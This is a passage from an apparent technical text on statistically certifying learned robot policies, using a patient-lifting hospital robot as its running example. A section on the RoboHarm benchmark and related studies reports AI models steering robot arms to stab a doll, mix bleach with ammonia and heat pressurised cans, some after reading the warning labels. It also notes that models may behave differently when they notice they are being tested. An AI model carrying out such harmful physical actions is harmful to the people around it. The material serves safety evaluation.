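Current practice already includes much of this. Action chunking is nearly universal, diffusion models and their relatives are common, and position commands with a low-level controller are widespread in manipulation. Deliberately adding noise is less standard. For example, the task-specific diffusion policies in Goyal's tests learned from demonstrations with no added disturbances or examples of recovery.

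A system can use a method from a theorem without meeting the theorem's conditions. A position controller makes a free arm settle, but the bounds concern the whole state, including the patient. Accurate arm movements won't stop a sling that has started to slip. Contact also breaks the smoothness assumption, because a hook that misses its ring by a millimetre leads to a very different next state.

Measuring the stability constants on real hardware would be slow. Goyal's method repeats the same moment with eight different errors, which is simple in a simulator that can restore any state exactly, but nobody can put a patient and a sling back into the same position each time. His predictors used camera images and joint readings to predict, with partial success, whether a deviation would grow. This suggests a faster check, but the predictors were trained on simulated labels.

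A hospital could measure the robot's prediction error on held-out demonstrations. If the runs are independent and commands have a known range, Hoeffding's inequality gives a finite-sample bound on that error. To bound the robot's behaviour, the hospital must multiply that bound by a factor that depends on $C$, $\rho$ and the policy's smoothness. When $C$ and $L$ are both 1, the earlier factor for a stable policy is 30 at $\rho = 0.9$ and 300 at $\rho = 0.99$, and there is no such bound if $\rho$ reaches 1.

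## Bounding performance from test runs and recorded data

A hospital can run the finished robot and count how often it fails instead of estimating stability constants. The hospital doesn't need to know how the robot learned, how large its network is or whether small errors grow, because every trial includes the effects of all three. But somebody has to judge after each trial whether the robot did well.

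### Counting failures

Suppose the robot fails each lift with an unknown probability $p$, independently of the other lifts. The chance of $n$ successes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. After such a clean record, the hospital can rule out every $p$ that would have produced it with probability below $\delta$, which leaves

$$p \le 1 - \delta^{1/n}.$$

For 59 lifts and $\delta = 0.05$, the limit is 4.95%, so 59 successes in 59 trials show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%. With 58 lifts, the limit would be 5.03%. The number 59 also appeared earlier for the 0.95 value at risk, in both cases because $0.95^{59}$ is just below 0.05.

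When the hospital sees $k$ failures, the upper limit is the value of $p$ at which $k$ or fewer failures would have probability $\delta$:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i} = \delta.$$

This is the *Clopper–Pearson bound*. The table shows how many trials the hospital needs, depending on how many failures it decides beforehand to tolerate.

| Failures tolerated | Trials to show a rate below 5% | Trials to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 | Chance that a robot with a 1% failure rate passes the 5% test |
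|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 29,956 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | about 47,400 | 76% |
| 4 | 181 | about 91,500 | 96% |

Good robots often fail the shortest test, which requires 59 lifts without a failure. A robot that fails once in 100 lifts on average has only about a 55% chance of passing. The test lengths in the third column make this method impractical for certifying that accidents are rare. At five minutes per lift, 30,000 lifts would take 104 days without a break, and one dropped patient would mean starting a longer test.

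Hoeffding's inequality would require far more trials, because it holds for any distribution between 0 and 1 and does not account for the low variance of outcomes when the failure rate is near zero. Showing a failure rate below 5% would take 600 trials without a failure, and showing one below 1 in 10,000 would take about 150 million.

The clean-record limit still holds for the average failure rate over the lifts in the test when some lifts are harder than others. If lift $i$ succeeds with probability $q_i$, the chance that all $n$ succeed is the product of the $q_i$, which is never more than the $n$th power of their average. To extend the limit to future patients, the hospital must choose its test patients at random from the same population. Even then, a failure rate of 4% could mean that the robot fails occasionally with everyone, or that it always fails with the one patient in 25 who has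 a certain kind of injury.

### What fifty trials of a cloned policy can show

Researchers usually test behaviour-cloned policies fewer than 50 times and report the share of successes. In *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024) propose reporting a lower bound on the success rate instead. Their bound is slightly tighter than the standard Clopper–Pearson bound. They add a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes, which makes the confidence exactly 95% rather than at least 95%. Because of this random number, two laboratories with identical results can report different bounds.

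The two tests used a robot that had learned to pour ice from a red cup into a sink, with nothing else on the table. One added another red object to the scene, and the other added objects of different colours.

| Scene | Successes | Vincent and colleagues' bound | Clopper–Pearson | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another red object | 4 of 50 | 3.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| No other red object | 38 of 50 | 64.1% | 64.0% | 58.7% |

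Someone who needs a success rate of 60% could use the robot in the second kind of scene but not in the first. If they had used Hoeffding's inequality, they would have rejected the robot in both.

To check the method, Vincent and colleagues changed the colours in five simulated manipulation tasks and computed 100 bounds for each task, each from 40 runs. Depending on the task, 90 to 97 of the 100 bounds held, about what one would expect at 95% confidence. The plain averages overestimated performance about half the time. Changing an object's colour hurt performance a lot when the robot had to pick up a can but hardly at all when it had to lift a cube, so a hospital can't easily guess which differences between wards matter without testing there.

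If a nurse scores each lift on a scale, the same approach can bound the whole distribution of scores. Let $F(x)$ be the true share of lifts that score $x$ or less and $F_n(x)$ the share in the test. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$F(x) \le F_n(x) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} \quad \text{for every } x \text{ at once.}$$

For 50 lifts the margin is 17.3 percentage points. Vincent and colleagues use an exact version of the bound, which has a somewhat smaller margin. If two of the 50 lifts scored 3 or less, the upper limit on the share of all lifts scoring that low would be 21.3%. A hospital that had picked the threshold of 3 before testing could use the binomial limit, which is 12.1%. The wider margin lets the hospital examine every threshold after testing, including low ones that reveal the rare bad lifts an average hides.

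These bounds assume independent trials under constant conditions. Vincent and colleagues warn against letting the lighting change during the trials, for example as the sun sets, and against running trials until enough of them have gone well.

### Deciding when to stop testing

Repeated tests, like the repeated checks of a loss bound described earlier, give a robot several chances to pass by luck. A robot that fails 5% of its lifts has a 4.8% chance of passing a single test of 59 lifts, but a 39% chance of passing at least one of ten such tests.

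The same problem arises when researchers compare two policies, run a standard significance test, find no clear difference and add more trials. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, developed STEP, a test that lets the evaluator check after every pair of trials. The evaluator chooses the allowed chance of a false claim, $\alpha$, and the largest number of trials per policy, $N_{\max}$. STEP spreads $\alpha$ evenly over the planned trials, so the allowed chance of having made a false claim after $n$ trials per policy is $\alpha n/N_{\max}$. Before testing begins, a linear program computes which combinations of successes are unlikely enough to justify stopping within that limit.

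For example, with $\alpha = 0.05$ and $N_{\max} = 50$, the allowance after four trials of each policy is 0.004. Suppose the new policy has succeeded four times and the old one has failed four times. If both policies succeed with the same probability $p$, this outcome has probability $(p(1-p))^4$, which is at most 1/256, or about 0.0039. The evaluator can stop there, provided the test has not already used any of its allowance. After three trials of each policy with the same pattern, the probability could be as high as 1/64, which exceeds the allowance.

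| Comparison | Success rates | Trials available per policy | Trials STEP needed per policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel, early and late in training | 56%, 92% | 50 | 19–23 |
| Cleaning a spill, unfamiliar and familiar objects | 28%, 80% | 50 | 8–13 |
| Carrot on a plate, more and fewer distracting objects | 59%, 68% | 100 | undecided |
| Carrot on a plate, two vision-language-action models | 68%, 76% | 100 | undecided |
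| Spoon on a towel (simulated) | 8.4%, 38.6% | 500 | 36 |
| Aubergine in a basket (simulated) | 40.0%, 56.4% | 500 | 131 |
| Stacking a cube (simulated) | 0%, 3% | 500 | 225 |

The ranges come from setting $N_{\max}$ to 50, 200 or 500. Raising it from 50 to 500 delayed the decision by only four or five trials, so an evaluator can safely set a generous limit.

On the physical towel and spill tasks, older sequential tests did about as well as STEP. On the three simulated tasks, STEP needed 392 trials per policy in total, compared with 554 and 578 for the other two methods. Most of this saving of up to 32% came from the cube-stacking task. One of the older methods relies on Ville's inequality, like the always-valid set of rewards in the section on asking for demonstrations, and stays valid for any number of trials. This guarantee can take extra trials, and an evaluator who knows that testing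 will end after a few hundred doesn't need it.

The undecided comparisons may be the most useful result. A difference of eight or nine percentage points after 100 trials of each policy is larger than many differences that researchers present as progress. Snyder and colleagues estimate that confirming it would require raising the trial limit to about 500, even if the observed rates were exactly right. Failing to find a difference also doesn't show that two policies are equally good.

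A hospital may need to know more than which of two robots is better, since both could be unsafe. Vincent and colleagues therefore prefer to bound each policy's performance separately. For two published robot models, RT-2 and VC-1, they computed a lower bound on RT-2's performance and an upper bound on VC-1's, each with 97.5% confidence. RT-2's lower bound was above VC-1's upper bound in all three settings, so RT-2 was better in each with 95% confidence. The lower bound also gives the evaluator a minimum level of performance to expect from RT-2.

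### Adding simulated trials

Simulated lifts take almost no time or money, but a simulator gets friction, lighting and contact slightly wrong, so a bound computed from simulation alone applies only to the simulated robot. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) use a small number of real trials to measure the simulator's error and subtract it.

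1. Draw many situations at random, for example different objects in different positions.
2. Rebuild each one in the simulator and run the policy there.
3. Choose a few of the situations at random and run the policy in them on the real robot as well.
4. Add the average difference between real and simulated scores to the average simulated score.

In one version of the method, the $n$ paired situations are separate from the $N$ that are only simulated. If $Y_i$ is the score of a real trial and $f_i$ the score of a simulated one, the estimate is

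$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(Y_i - f_i\right).$$

Suppose the robot succeeds in 90% of 1,000 simulated lifts. In 50 other situations, it succeeds 46 times in simulation but only 40 times in reality. That difference gives a correction of −12 percentage points, so the estimated real success rate is 78%.

The simulated scores cancel on average, so a bad simulator makes the estimate noisier but not biased. If the robot succeeds in 80% of real lifts, the score from a single real trial has a variance of $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$. If simulation and reality disagree on 10% of lifts, equally often in each direction, the difference $Y_i - f_i$ has a variance of 0.10. With very many simulations, 63 paired trials are then about as informative as 100 real trials without a simulator. If the two disagree on 20% of lifts, the variance rises to 0.20, which is more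 than 0.16, so the hospital would do better to ignore the simulator.

To turn the estimate into a finite-sample interval, Badithela and colleagues use a newer inequality, related to Hoeffding's, that gives tighter bounds when the data vary little. They tested a diffusion policy trained for one task and a version of $\pi_0$ fine-tuned on several tasks. The method needed 20–25% fewer real trials to reach similarly tight bounds, a modest saving given the effort of building a matching simulation of every scene. They also describe a case in which the simulator was too inaccurate to help, and a hedged version of the method that assigns a quarter of the allowed error probability to an interval computed from the real trials alone.

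The real trials in step 3 must be chosen at random. If technicians run them wherever the room is easiest to set up, the correction will apply only to rooms like those. For patient lifting, step 2 is the harder problem because nobody has a simulated patient who tenses up at the right moment. The guarantee would still hold with a poor simulation of the patient, but the savings would probably disappear.

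### Guarantees for new environments

So far the tests used situations that played no part in training. A robot's record in its training environments is a poor guide to its performance elsewhere, because the training algorithm chose the policy for doing well in exactly those environments. *PAC-Bayes* bounds correct for this choice, so the same environments can serve for training and for the guarantee. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".)

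The idea is easiest to see with a finite list of candidate policies. Before looking at the training environments, give each policy $\pi$ a share $P_0(\pi)$ of the allowed error $\delta$, with the shares summing to 1. Write $C(\pi)$ for the policy's average cost in new environments, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\hat C(\pi)$ for its average cost in $N$ training environments. Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound then give, for all the policies at once,

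$$C(\pi) \le \hat C(\pi) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P_0(\pi)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2N}}.$$

A policy that looked likely to be chosen from the start gets a tight bound, while a surprising choice pays a penalty.

A neural network has infinitely many possible settings, so each one would get a share of zero. PAC-Bayes therefore replaces the single policy by a probability distribution $P$ over policies, from which the robot draws one before each run. The penalty becomes the KL divergence between $P$ and the starting distribution $P_0$, which measures how far training has moved the distribution:

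$$C(P) \le \hat C(P) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0) + \ln\frac{2\sqrt{N}}{\delta}}{2N}}.$$

With 500 training environments and 95% confidence, the added margin is 8.2 percentage points if the distribution doesn't move, 13 points if the divergence is 10, and 33 points if it is 100. Training a large network from scratch can easily produce a much larger divergence, and the bound then exceeds 1.

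In *Generalization Guarantees for Imitation Learning*, Ren, Veer and Majumdar (2020) keep the divergence small by using the demonstrations to choose $P_0$. They first train a network to imitate the expert's different ways of doing a task, and a short list of random numbers selects among them. They then freeze the network and adjust only the distribution of those numbers, using the bound computed from new simulated environments as the training objective. They obtained useful bounds for grasping mugs of different shapes, pushing objects across a table and navigating indoors from camera images, and they also tried the first two tasks on a real arm.

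The bound holds for new environments from the same distribution as the training ones. A robot trained on a random sample of mugs has a guarantee for other mugs from that source but not for wine glasses. Because the environments were simulated, the guarantee covers only simulated mugs, and the trials on the real arm are evidence that it extends to real ones. A hospital that can collect fresh test environments gets a tighter bound from them, since 500 independent tests of a single finished policy have a Hoeffding margin of only 5.5 percentage points. PAC-Bayes is more useful when environments are scarce and all are needed for training.

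### Evaluating a policy from recordings of another

*Off-policy evaluation* uses recordings of an older policy to estimate how well a new one would perform. A hospital, for example, could use it to assess a new policy before using that policy on a patient. The standard tool, *importance weighting*, counts a recorded run more heavily if the new policy would have been more likely than the older one to produce it.

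Let $\pi_b$ be the policy that produced the recordings and $\pi_e$ the one to evaluate. The probability of a run is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the probabilities in the physics. The physics is the same for both policies and cancels in the ratio, which leaves

$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{H}\frac{\pi_e(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

If $G$ is the return of a recorded run, the average of $wG$ over runs of the old policy equals the expected return of the new one. This requires no model of the physics and no new trials, but the old policy must sometimes take every action that the new one might take, and its action probabilities must be known. An engineer can read these probabilities from a robot's software but has to estimate them for a nurse's demonstrations, and the estimate of the return is then no longer guaranteed to be unbiased.

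The difficulty is that the weights are products. Suppose that at each step the old policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, while the new one prefers one of them with probability 0.8. Each factor is either 1.6 or 0.4. The average weight is always 1, but the average squared weight is

$$\left(\frac{1.6^2 + 0.4^2}{2}\right)^{H} = 1.36^H,$$

which is about 22 after 10 steps and about $2 \times 10^{13}$ after 100. A typical weight after 100 steps is around $2 \times 10^{-10}$, and the largest possible one is above $10^{20}$. Nearly every dataset then gives an estimate close to zero, because it contains none of the extremely rare runs that carry almost all the weight. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't help, since its margin is proportional to the largest possible value.

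The weights vary much less if the two policies are similar. With probabilities of 0.55 and 0.5, the average squared weight is only 2.7 after 100 steps. It grows to about 21,000 after 1,000 steps, which a robot issuing ten commands per second reaches in under two minutes. The method fails for deterministic policies with continuous actions, because two such policies almost never choose exactly the same command.

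Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of runs reduces the variance but introduces a bias that disappears only as the data grow. Weighting each reward by only the factors up to the step where it is received also helps, because a reward doesn't depend on later actions.

Despite these problems, Niekum's group argues that data from another policy can be better for evaluating a policy than data from running it. Suppose the new policy takes a dangerous action with probability 0.001 at a single point, the action causes a loss of 1,000, and nothing else causes any loss. The expected loss is 1. If we run the new policy, 999 runs in 1,000 on average give an estimate of 0, and the variance per run is 999. If the data instead come from a policy that takes the dangerous action half the time, each run with that action has a weight of 0.002 and contributes 2, while the others contribute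 0. The average is still 1, but the variance is also 1, so one run of this policy gives as precise an estimate as 999 runs of the new one.

*Data-Efficient Policy Evaluation Through Behavior Policy Search* (Hanna, Thomas and colleagues, 2017) turns this into an algorithm that adjusts the data-collecting policy step by step to make the estimate less variable. In the hospital example, however, the most informative policy drops the most patients, so the method should be used in a simulator or with a dummy.

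A related belief is that a model of the physics with errors in it must bias any estimate that uses it. This is true if one simply runs the new policy inside the model. But the model can also serve as a first guess that real data correct. For a task with one step, let $\hat r(s,a)$ be the model's predicted reward. The *doubly robust* estimate is the model's prediction for the new policy plus a weighted correction,

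$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_e}\left[\hat r(s,a)\right] + w\left(r - \hat r(s,a)\right).$$

If the model was fitted to other data, its predictions cancel when averaged over the recordings, leaving only the true expected reward. Badithela and colleagues apply the same method to simulators, but here importance weights are added because the recordings come from a different policy. If the model is good, the differences in brackets are small, so even large weights cause less error. In longer tasks, the correction is repeated at every step.

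*Bootstrapping with Models* (Hanna, Stone and Niekum, 2017) combines a weighted version of this estimate with the bootstrap, the "semi-safe" method described earlier, to get confidence intervals from limited data. Exact finite-sample bounds for long tasks are usually too wide to be useful, so people accept a weaker guarantee to get tighter bounds.

All of these methods need a reward signal to compute the return $G$. Someone has to decide what counts as success, unless an engineer samples rewards from a posterior.

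### When success is the wrong thing to measure

In September 2026, the robot-testing company Robocurve published RoboHarm, a benchmark in which completing the task is the bad outcome. Three systems controlled the same pair of robot arms on five tasks: stabbing a baby doll, putting a can of compressed air on a burner, putting a screwdriver into a toaster, placing a power bank in a pot of water, and pouring containers labelled as bleach and ammonia into one cup. Each system received each instruction 20 times. Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* reports the results.

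| System | Refusals on safety grounds, of 100 | Tasks completed, of those attempted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 20 | 34 of 80 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 | 60 of 97 |
| MolmoAct2 | 0 | 6 of 71 |

Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra are general-purpose language models that received camera images and sent back arm positions. Digital Trends' *Worrying tests show AI robots following dangerous instructions like stabbing* points out that MolmoAct2, a vision-language-action model, cannot refuse in words. MolmoAct2 completed few tasks because it was clumsy. Shortly before, it had completed none of 100 tasks in an ordinary test of handling stationery. The arm overheated in 25 of the 300 trials, and Robocurve scored most of these as failed attempts.

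GPT-6 Astra did best by the usual measure of robot performance. It completed 17 of the 19 doll stabbings that it didn't decline, and the binomial bound puts its success rate on those above 70% with 95% confidence. The calculation is correct, but a hospital that saw only this number would have evidence that the robot is competent and wouldn't know that it had stabbed dolls on request.

Claude Fable 5.1 refused all 20 trials with the doll. The clean-record formula turns this into a refusal rate of at least

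$$0.05^{1/20} \approx 86\%,$$

with 95% confidence, for that wording and that scene. Even this is slightly generous, because the doll task is the best of 15 combinations of system and task, and someone who picks it after seeing the results should allow for all 15. Dividing the 5% error among them lowers the bound to 75%. On the other four tasks the same system refused none of 80 trials, so its average refusal rate there is below 3.7%.

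The restriction to one wording and scene matters in practice. GPT-6 Astra gave no safety refusals in 20 trials with the doll, which limits its refusal rate in that test to at most 14%. Yet in *Inspect Robots* (2026), a test on the same type of arms published a month later, it refused to mutilate a human-shaped object in most trials. This does not invalidate the 14% bound, which covered only the earlier set-up.

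### Refusing in words and refusing in action

A hospital that tests refusals with text questions instead of robot trials may overestimate how often the model will refuse when it controls a robot. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) gave the five RoboHarm tasks to seven language models, first as written requests for instructions and then as commands to a robot. The models refused 73% of the written requests but only 19% of the commands when they controlled the gripper's position in simulation. On the real robot, six of the models refused 18% of 612 trials with the same type of control.

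GPT-5.6 Sol refused every written request in ten samples for each of five tasks, which supports an average refusal rate above 94%. The same model refused nothing on the real robot, although only the interface differed. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol together complied in all 201 real trials, so the average refusal rate over those trials was below 1.5% with 95% confidence.

Simulation predicted the models' real behavior better than text did. With gripper control, each model refused about as often in simulation as in reality. When the models controlled the joints directly, they refused 41% of 252 real trials but 31% of simulated ones. Part of the difference came from GPT-6 Astra, which refused half of its real toaster trials because it couldn't verify that the toaster was unplugged. No agent controlling the arms in simulation refused for that reason.

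The transcripts also show that a refusal rate combines different kinds of failure. GPT-6 Sol never recognised the doll, describing it as a "white bag-like object". Claude Fable 5.1 read the labels on the bleach and ammonia in 21 of 22 trials with gripper control and still attempted to pour in 18 of those 21. No model mentioned pressure, explosions or flammability in any of the 174 runs in which it put the can on the burner, although the same models cite these dangers in text. In three attempts GPT-5.6 Sol identified the doll correctly and stabbed it anyway. Better cameras might correct the misidentification, but they would not prevent a model from stabbing a doll it has already recognised.

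Stabbing a doll isn't obviously wrong, since it harms nobody and a training centre might have good reasons for asking. Of the 69 refusals the models made before moving, 35 were based on the possibility that the doll was a real infant. Sun and colleagues accept that the act is not intrinsically violent, and base their argument on GPT-5.6 Sol's consistent refusal in text when it had the same list of objects. The other tasks are less ambiguous, but someone still had to decide that refusing was the right response, and the benchmark measures agreement with that decision.

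A robot that refuses every instruction would pass the whole benchmark, so a hospital would have to test harmless requests alongside dangerous ones. It should also vary the wording and scene, because each RoboHarm task has only one of each. A clean record on 59 requests drawn at random from a large collection supports a claim about the whole collection, but repeating one request 59 times tests only that request. The robot should not be able to tell that it is being tested, because Sun and colleagues expect models that notice a test to refuse more often than they would on a ward.

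## Detecting failures and asking for help during operation

The hospital can't predict from a low failure rate in tests which lift will fail. If the robot could detect a problem during a lift, or detect beforehand that it was uncertain what the nurse wanted, it could stop and call her. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, describes such monitoring as easier to scale than verifying a policy before use, but with weaker guarantees. Most monitors compute a score that rises when the robot is in trouble, and they raise an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. *Conformal prediction* sets the threshold to give a finite-sample guarantee, however bad the model is.

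### A threshold from held-out examples

Suppose a network estimates a patient's weight from a camera image, and the robot needs an error margin wide enough for 95% of patients. *Split conformal prediction* finds this margin in three steps.

1. Set aside $n$ patients whom the network never saw in training, and compute a score for each, here the absolute error in kilograms.
2. Sort the scores and take the $k$-th smallest as the threshold $\hat q$, where $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil$ and $\epsilon$ is the allowed error rate.
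3. For a new patient, report every weight whose score would be at most $\hat q$, which means the network's estimate plus or minus $\hat q$.

The proof only counts ranks. If the new patient is exchangeable with the $n$ others, the new score is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to $n+1$ among all the scores. It lies at or below the $k$-th smallest calibration score whenever its rank is at most $k$, so

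$$\Pr\left[\text{new score} \le \hat q\right] \ge \frac{k}{n+1} \ge 1-\epsilon.$$

The Bayesian loss bound used the same argument but also required the correct prior and model of the human. Here exchangeability is enough, and the hospital ensures it by choosing patients at random. The proof doesn't depend on the network's accuracy. An inaccurate network has large errors, so its margin is wide, but the margin still covers 95% of patients.

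The threshold has to be one of the $n$ scores, so $k$ can't exceed $n$. For 95% coverage this requires $0.95(n+1) \le n$, or at least 19 patients. With exactly 19, the threshold is the largest error among them, and a new patient exceeds it with probability 1/20. With 18, even using the largest error as the threshold guarantees only 18/19 coverage, or 94.7%. Coverage of 99% requires at least 99 patients.

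These percentages are averages over both the new patient and the choice of calibration patients. If a thousand hospitals each calibrated on 19 patients, about 377 of them would get a margin that covers fewer than 95% of their future patients, including about 135 whose margin covers fewer than 90%. The rest would be above 95%, and the average across hospitals would be about 95%. A hospital that calibrates once and then uses the robot for years cares more about its own margin than about this average. To be 95% sure that its margin covers at least 95% of patients, it needs 59 calibration patients, the same number as in the test without failures and for the same reason. As with failure rates from test runs, neither guarantee holds separately for each kind of patient.

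### A planner that asks when more than one option remains

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied this to robots that follow spoken or written instructions. Its system, KnowNo, plans with a language model. Given a text description of the scene and an instruction such as "place the bowl in the microwave", the model writes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option for anything not listed. The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which step is right, and the system uses the model's probabilities for the five letters as confidences. During calibration, each example's score is 1 minus the confidence in the option the person meant. During operation, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least $1-\hat q$. It carries out the step if exactly one option remains and otherwise asks for help.

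With $\hat q = 0.8$, for instance, the robot keeps options with a confidence of 0.2 or more. If the model gives 0.55 to the plastic bowl and 0.35 to the metal one, the robot asks which bowl the person meant. If the model gives 0.9 to the plastic bowl, the robot puts that bowl in the microwave without asking.

When the right option is among those that remain, the robot either carries it out or lets the person choose it. The planner can go wrong only when the right option is missing, which happens no more often than the chosen error rate. Ren and colleagues wanted this bound to hold for one particular calibration set, so they labelled 400 examples and lowered the error rate used in calibration until they had 99% confidence. For a target of 85%, this requires a threshold with an average coverage of about 89%. Labelling took about 1.5 hours for single decisions and 4 hours for tasks with several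 steps.

A robot that always asks would also meet the guarantee, so the rate of asking matters as much as the success rate. The next table shows results on real robots with Google's PaLM 2 as the planner. The simpler rule adds up the model's confidences, from highest to lowest, until they pass a threshold. Ren and colleagues tuned that threshold in simulation so that both methods picked the right plan equally often.

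| Task | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, target 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps, 92% of trials |
| | Simpler rule | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps, 100% of trials |
| | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen tasks, target 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of trials |
| | Simpler rule | 87% | 75% | 81% of trials |
| | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

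The plans met their targets, but the task completion rate in the kitchen was nine percentage points below the target. The guarantee assumes that the text describes the scene correctly and that the arm can carry out any plan, but real arms sometimes drop things. It also assumes that people answer correctly. If the robot asked for help in 67% of trials and people picked the wrong option in one answer out of 20, the success rate would fall by about three more points.

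When Ren and colleagues replaced PaLM 2 with GPT-3.5, which favoured the answer letters D and E whatever the question, the right-plan rate stayed at 87% but the robot asked for help in 86% of trials. As expected from the rank argument, the worse model made the robot ask more often without causing more mistakes.

Both language models are more than three years old, so the help rates are only of historical interest. The multiple-choice design also doesn't suit vision-language-action models, which output movements without first listing options in words. Later researchers kept the calibration step but changed the score. Some measure how far the robot's action is from an expert's. Others measure how unfamiliar the camera images look or use the policy's internal signals to assess the run.

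### Calibrating on whole runs

The 500 decisions a robot makes during one lift aren't exchangeable, because each camera image looks much like the one before and the robot's own actions influence what comes next. If a strap slackens steadily and the score rises with it, the newest score is always the highest so far. Under exchangeability, the newest of $n+1$ scores would be the highest only once in $n+1$ times.

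One solution is to treat a whole run as a single example, since runs with different patients can be exchangeable even though the moments within them are not. For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues score each calibration run by its worst step, where the model had the least confidence in the right option. They then apply the resulting threshold at every step of a new run. The worst step passes exactly when all the steps pass, so the robot can check each step as it comes without knowing the later ones.

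Using one threshold for whole runs avoids losing coverage over many steps. If ten steps each had 95% coverage and their errors were independent, all ten would be right only about 60% of the time. Calibrating every step at 99.5% would restore at least 95% coverage for all ten by the union bound, but it would take at least 199 runs instead of 19.

A fixed threshold has a drawback for continuous movement. Scores may normally be high while the robot attaches the sling and low while it holds still, so a threshold that tolerates the first phase will miss trouble in the second. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, use a threshold that changes over time. They divide the successful calibration runs into two groups. The first group gives the average score $\mu_t$ at each moment and a typical spread $s_t$. For each run in the second group, they find the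 largest excess over the average,

$$\max_t \frac{\text{score}_t - \mu_t}{s_t},$$

and take the conformal quantile $h$ of these maxima. (The paper's appendix prints the difference with the opposite sign, which would limit how far scores fall below the average instead.) The alarm sounds when a score exceeds $\mu_t + h s_t$. A new successful run under the same conditions stays below this line from start to finish with probability at least $1-\epsilon$.

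### Adjusting the threshold during operation

Calibrating on whole runs still assumes that future runs resemble past ones. They won't if the nurse changes her mind about how the robot should lift, or if a patient who liked a firm grip no longer wants one after surgery. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) therefore adjusts the threshold during operation, using whatever corrections the expert gives.

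Their robot puts an interval of half-width $q_t$ around each action it plans. When the expert shows what she would have done, $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if her action lies outside the interval and 0 if it lies inside, and the robot updates

$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \frac{\gamma}{p_t}\left(\mathrm{err}_t - \alpha\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is the target miss rate, $\gamma$ a step size and $p_t$ the probability of getting feedback at that moment. Without feedback, $q_t$ stays the same. With $\alpha = 0.1$, $\gamma = 10$ mm and constant feedback, a miss widens the interval by 9 mm on each side and a hit narrows it by 1 mm, so the width settles where hits are nine times as common as misses. If feedback comes only a fifth of the time, each correction is five times as large, which keeps the average rate of adjustment the same. The robot asks for help when the interval gets wide. ConformalDAgger, the full method,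 then adds the expert's answers to the training data and retrains the policy, as in DAgger.

The guarantee requires no exchangeability. If $B$ is the largest possible error and $\gamma$ and $p$ are constant, the share of misses over $T$ steps differs from $\alpha$ by at most

$$\frac{B + \gamma/p}{\gamma T}.$$

With $B = 100$ mm and the other numbers as before, this is $15/T$. After 1,000 steps the miss rate is at most 11.5%, but after 100 steps it could still be 25%. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that real deployments are finite. Their method also resets the interval at the start of every episode, so $T$ never exceeds the length of one episode. They state the bound for the actual share of misses, but the proof averages over when feedback arrives. If by chance no feedback arrived, the interval would never change and the robot could miss at every step.

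Even a long-run miss rate that is exactly on target does not guarantee coverage at any particular moment. For example, a rule that repeatedly gave nine infinitely wide intervals and then an empty one would miss exactly 10% of the time and be useless. Even when the interval contains the expert's action, the robot's own action, at the centre of the interval, could be several centimetres away from it.

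The method reacted quickly when the expert switched to a new destination in one episode of a simulated cup-carrying task. The expert's share of control rose immediately from about 20% to about 60%. With an older method, which requests help when several trained policies disagree, it stayed near 30%. The miss rate peaked at 0.4 and settled at 0.2, compared with 1.0 and 0.4 for the older method. The two methods performed similarly when the expert's behaviour did not change.

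Zhao and colleagues also tested a real robot arm that had learned from 50 demonstrations to wipe a whiteboard in a straight line. When the teacher began wiping in zigzags, the robot asked for more help, and after retraining it made clearer zigzags than robots using two of the three other methods. The robot cannot judge whether a change is an improvement, so if a tired nurse started lifting carelessly, it would ask her for more help and learn to lift the same way.

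### Monitors for learned policies

ConformalDAgger needs an expert who is ready to take over. Other methods only monitor the robot, and they differ in what they observe and what data they need.

FAIL-Detect, by Xu and colleagues, learns only from successful runs because nobody can list every way a robot might fail. Its best-performing failure score comes from a network trained to turn camera features and joint positions from successful demonstrations into random noise with a known distribution. When the robot meets an unfamiliar scene, the network's output is usually too large to be typical noise, so its squared length serves as the score. Computing the score took about 0.04 seconds per step on one simulated task, while an earlier detector, which compares 256 sampled action sequences with the previous prediction, took 1.45 seconds. That detector is half of Sentinel, a monitor from *Unpacking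 Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024). The other half uses a vision-language model to judge whether the robot is making progress.

On two real tasks, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill, FAIL-Detect had a balanced accuracy of about 74%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes that raise no alarm, so random alarms would get 50%. If false alarms had stayed at the 5% target, 74% would mean catching only 53% of failures. The 74% is also somewhat optimistic, because it averages results from the best of several scores in each setting, and a hospital would have to choose a score beforehand.

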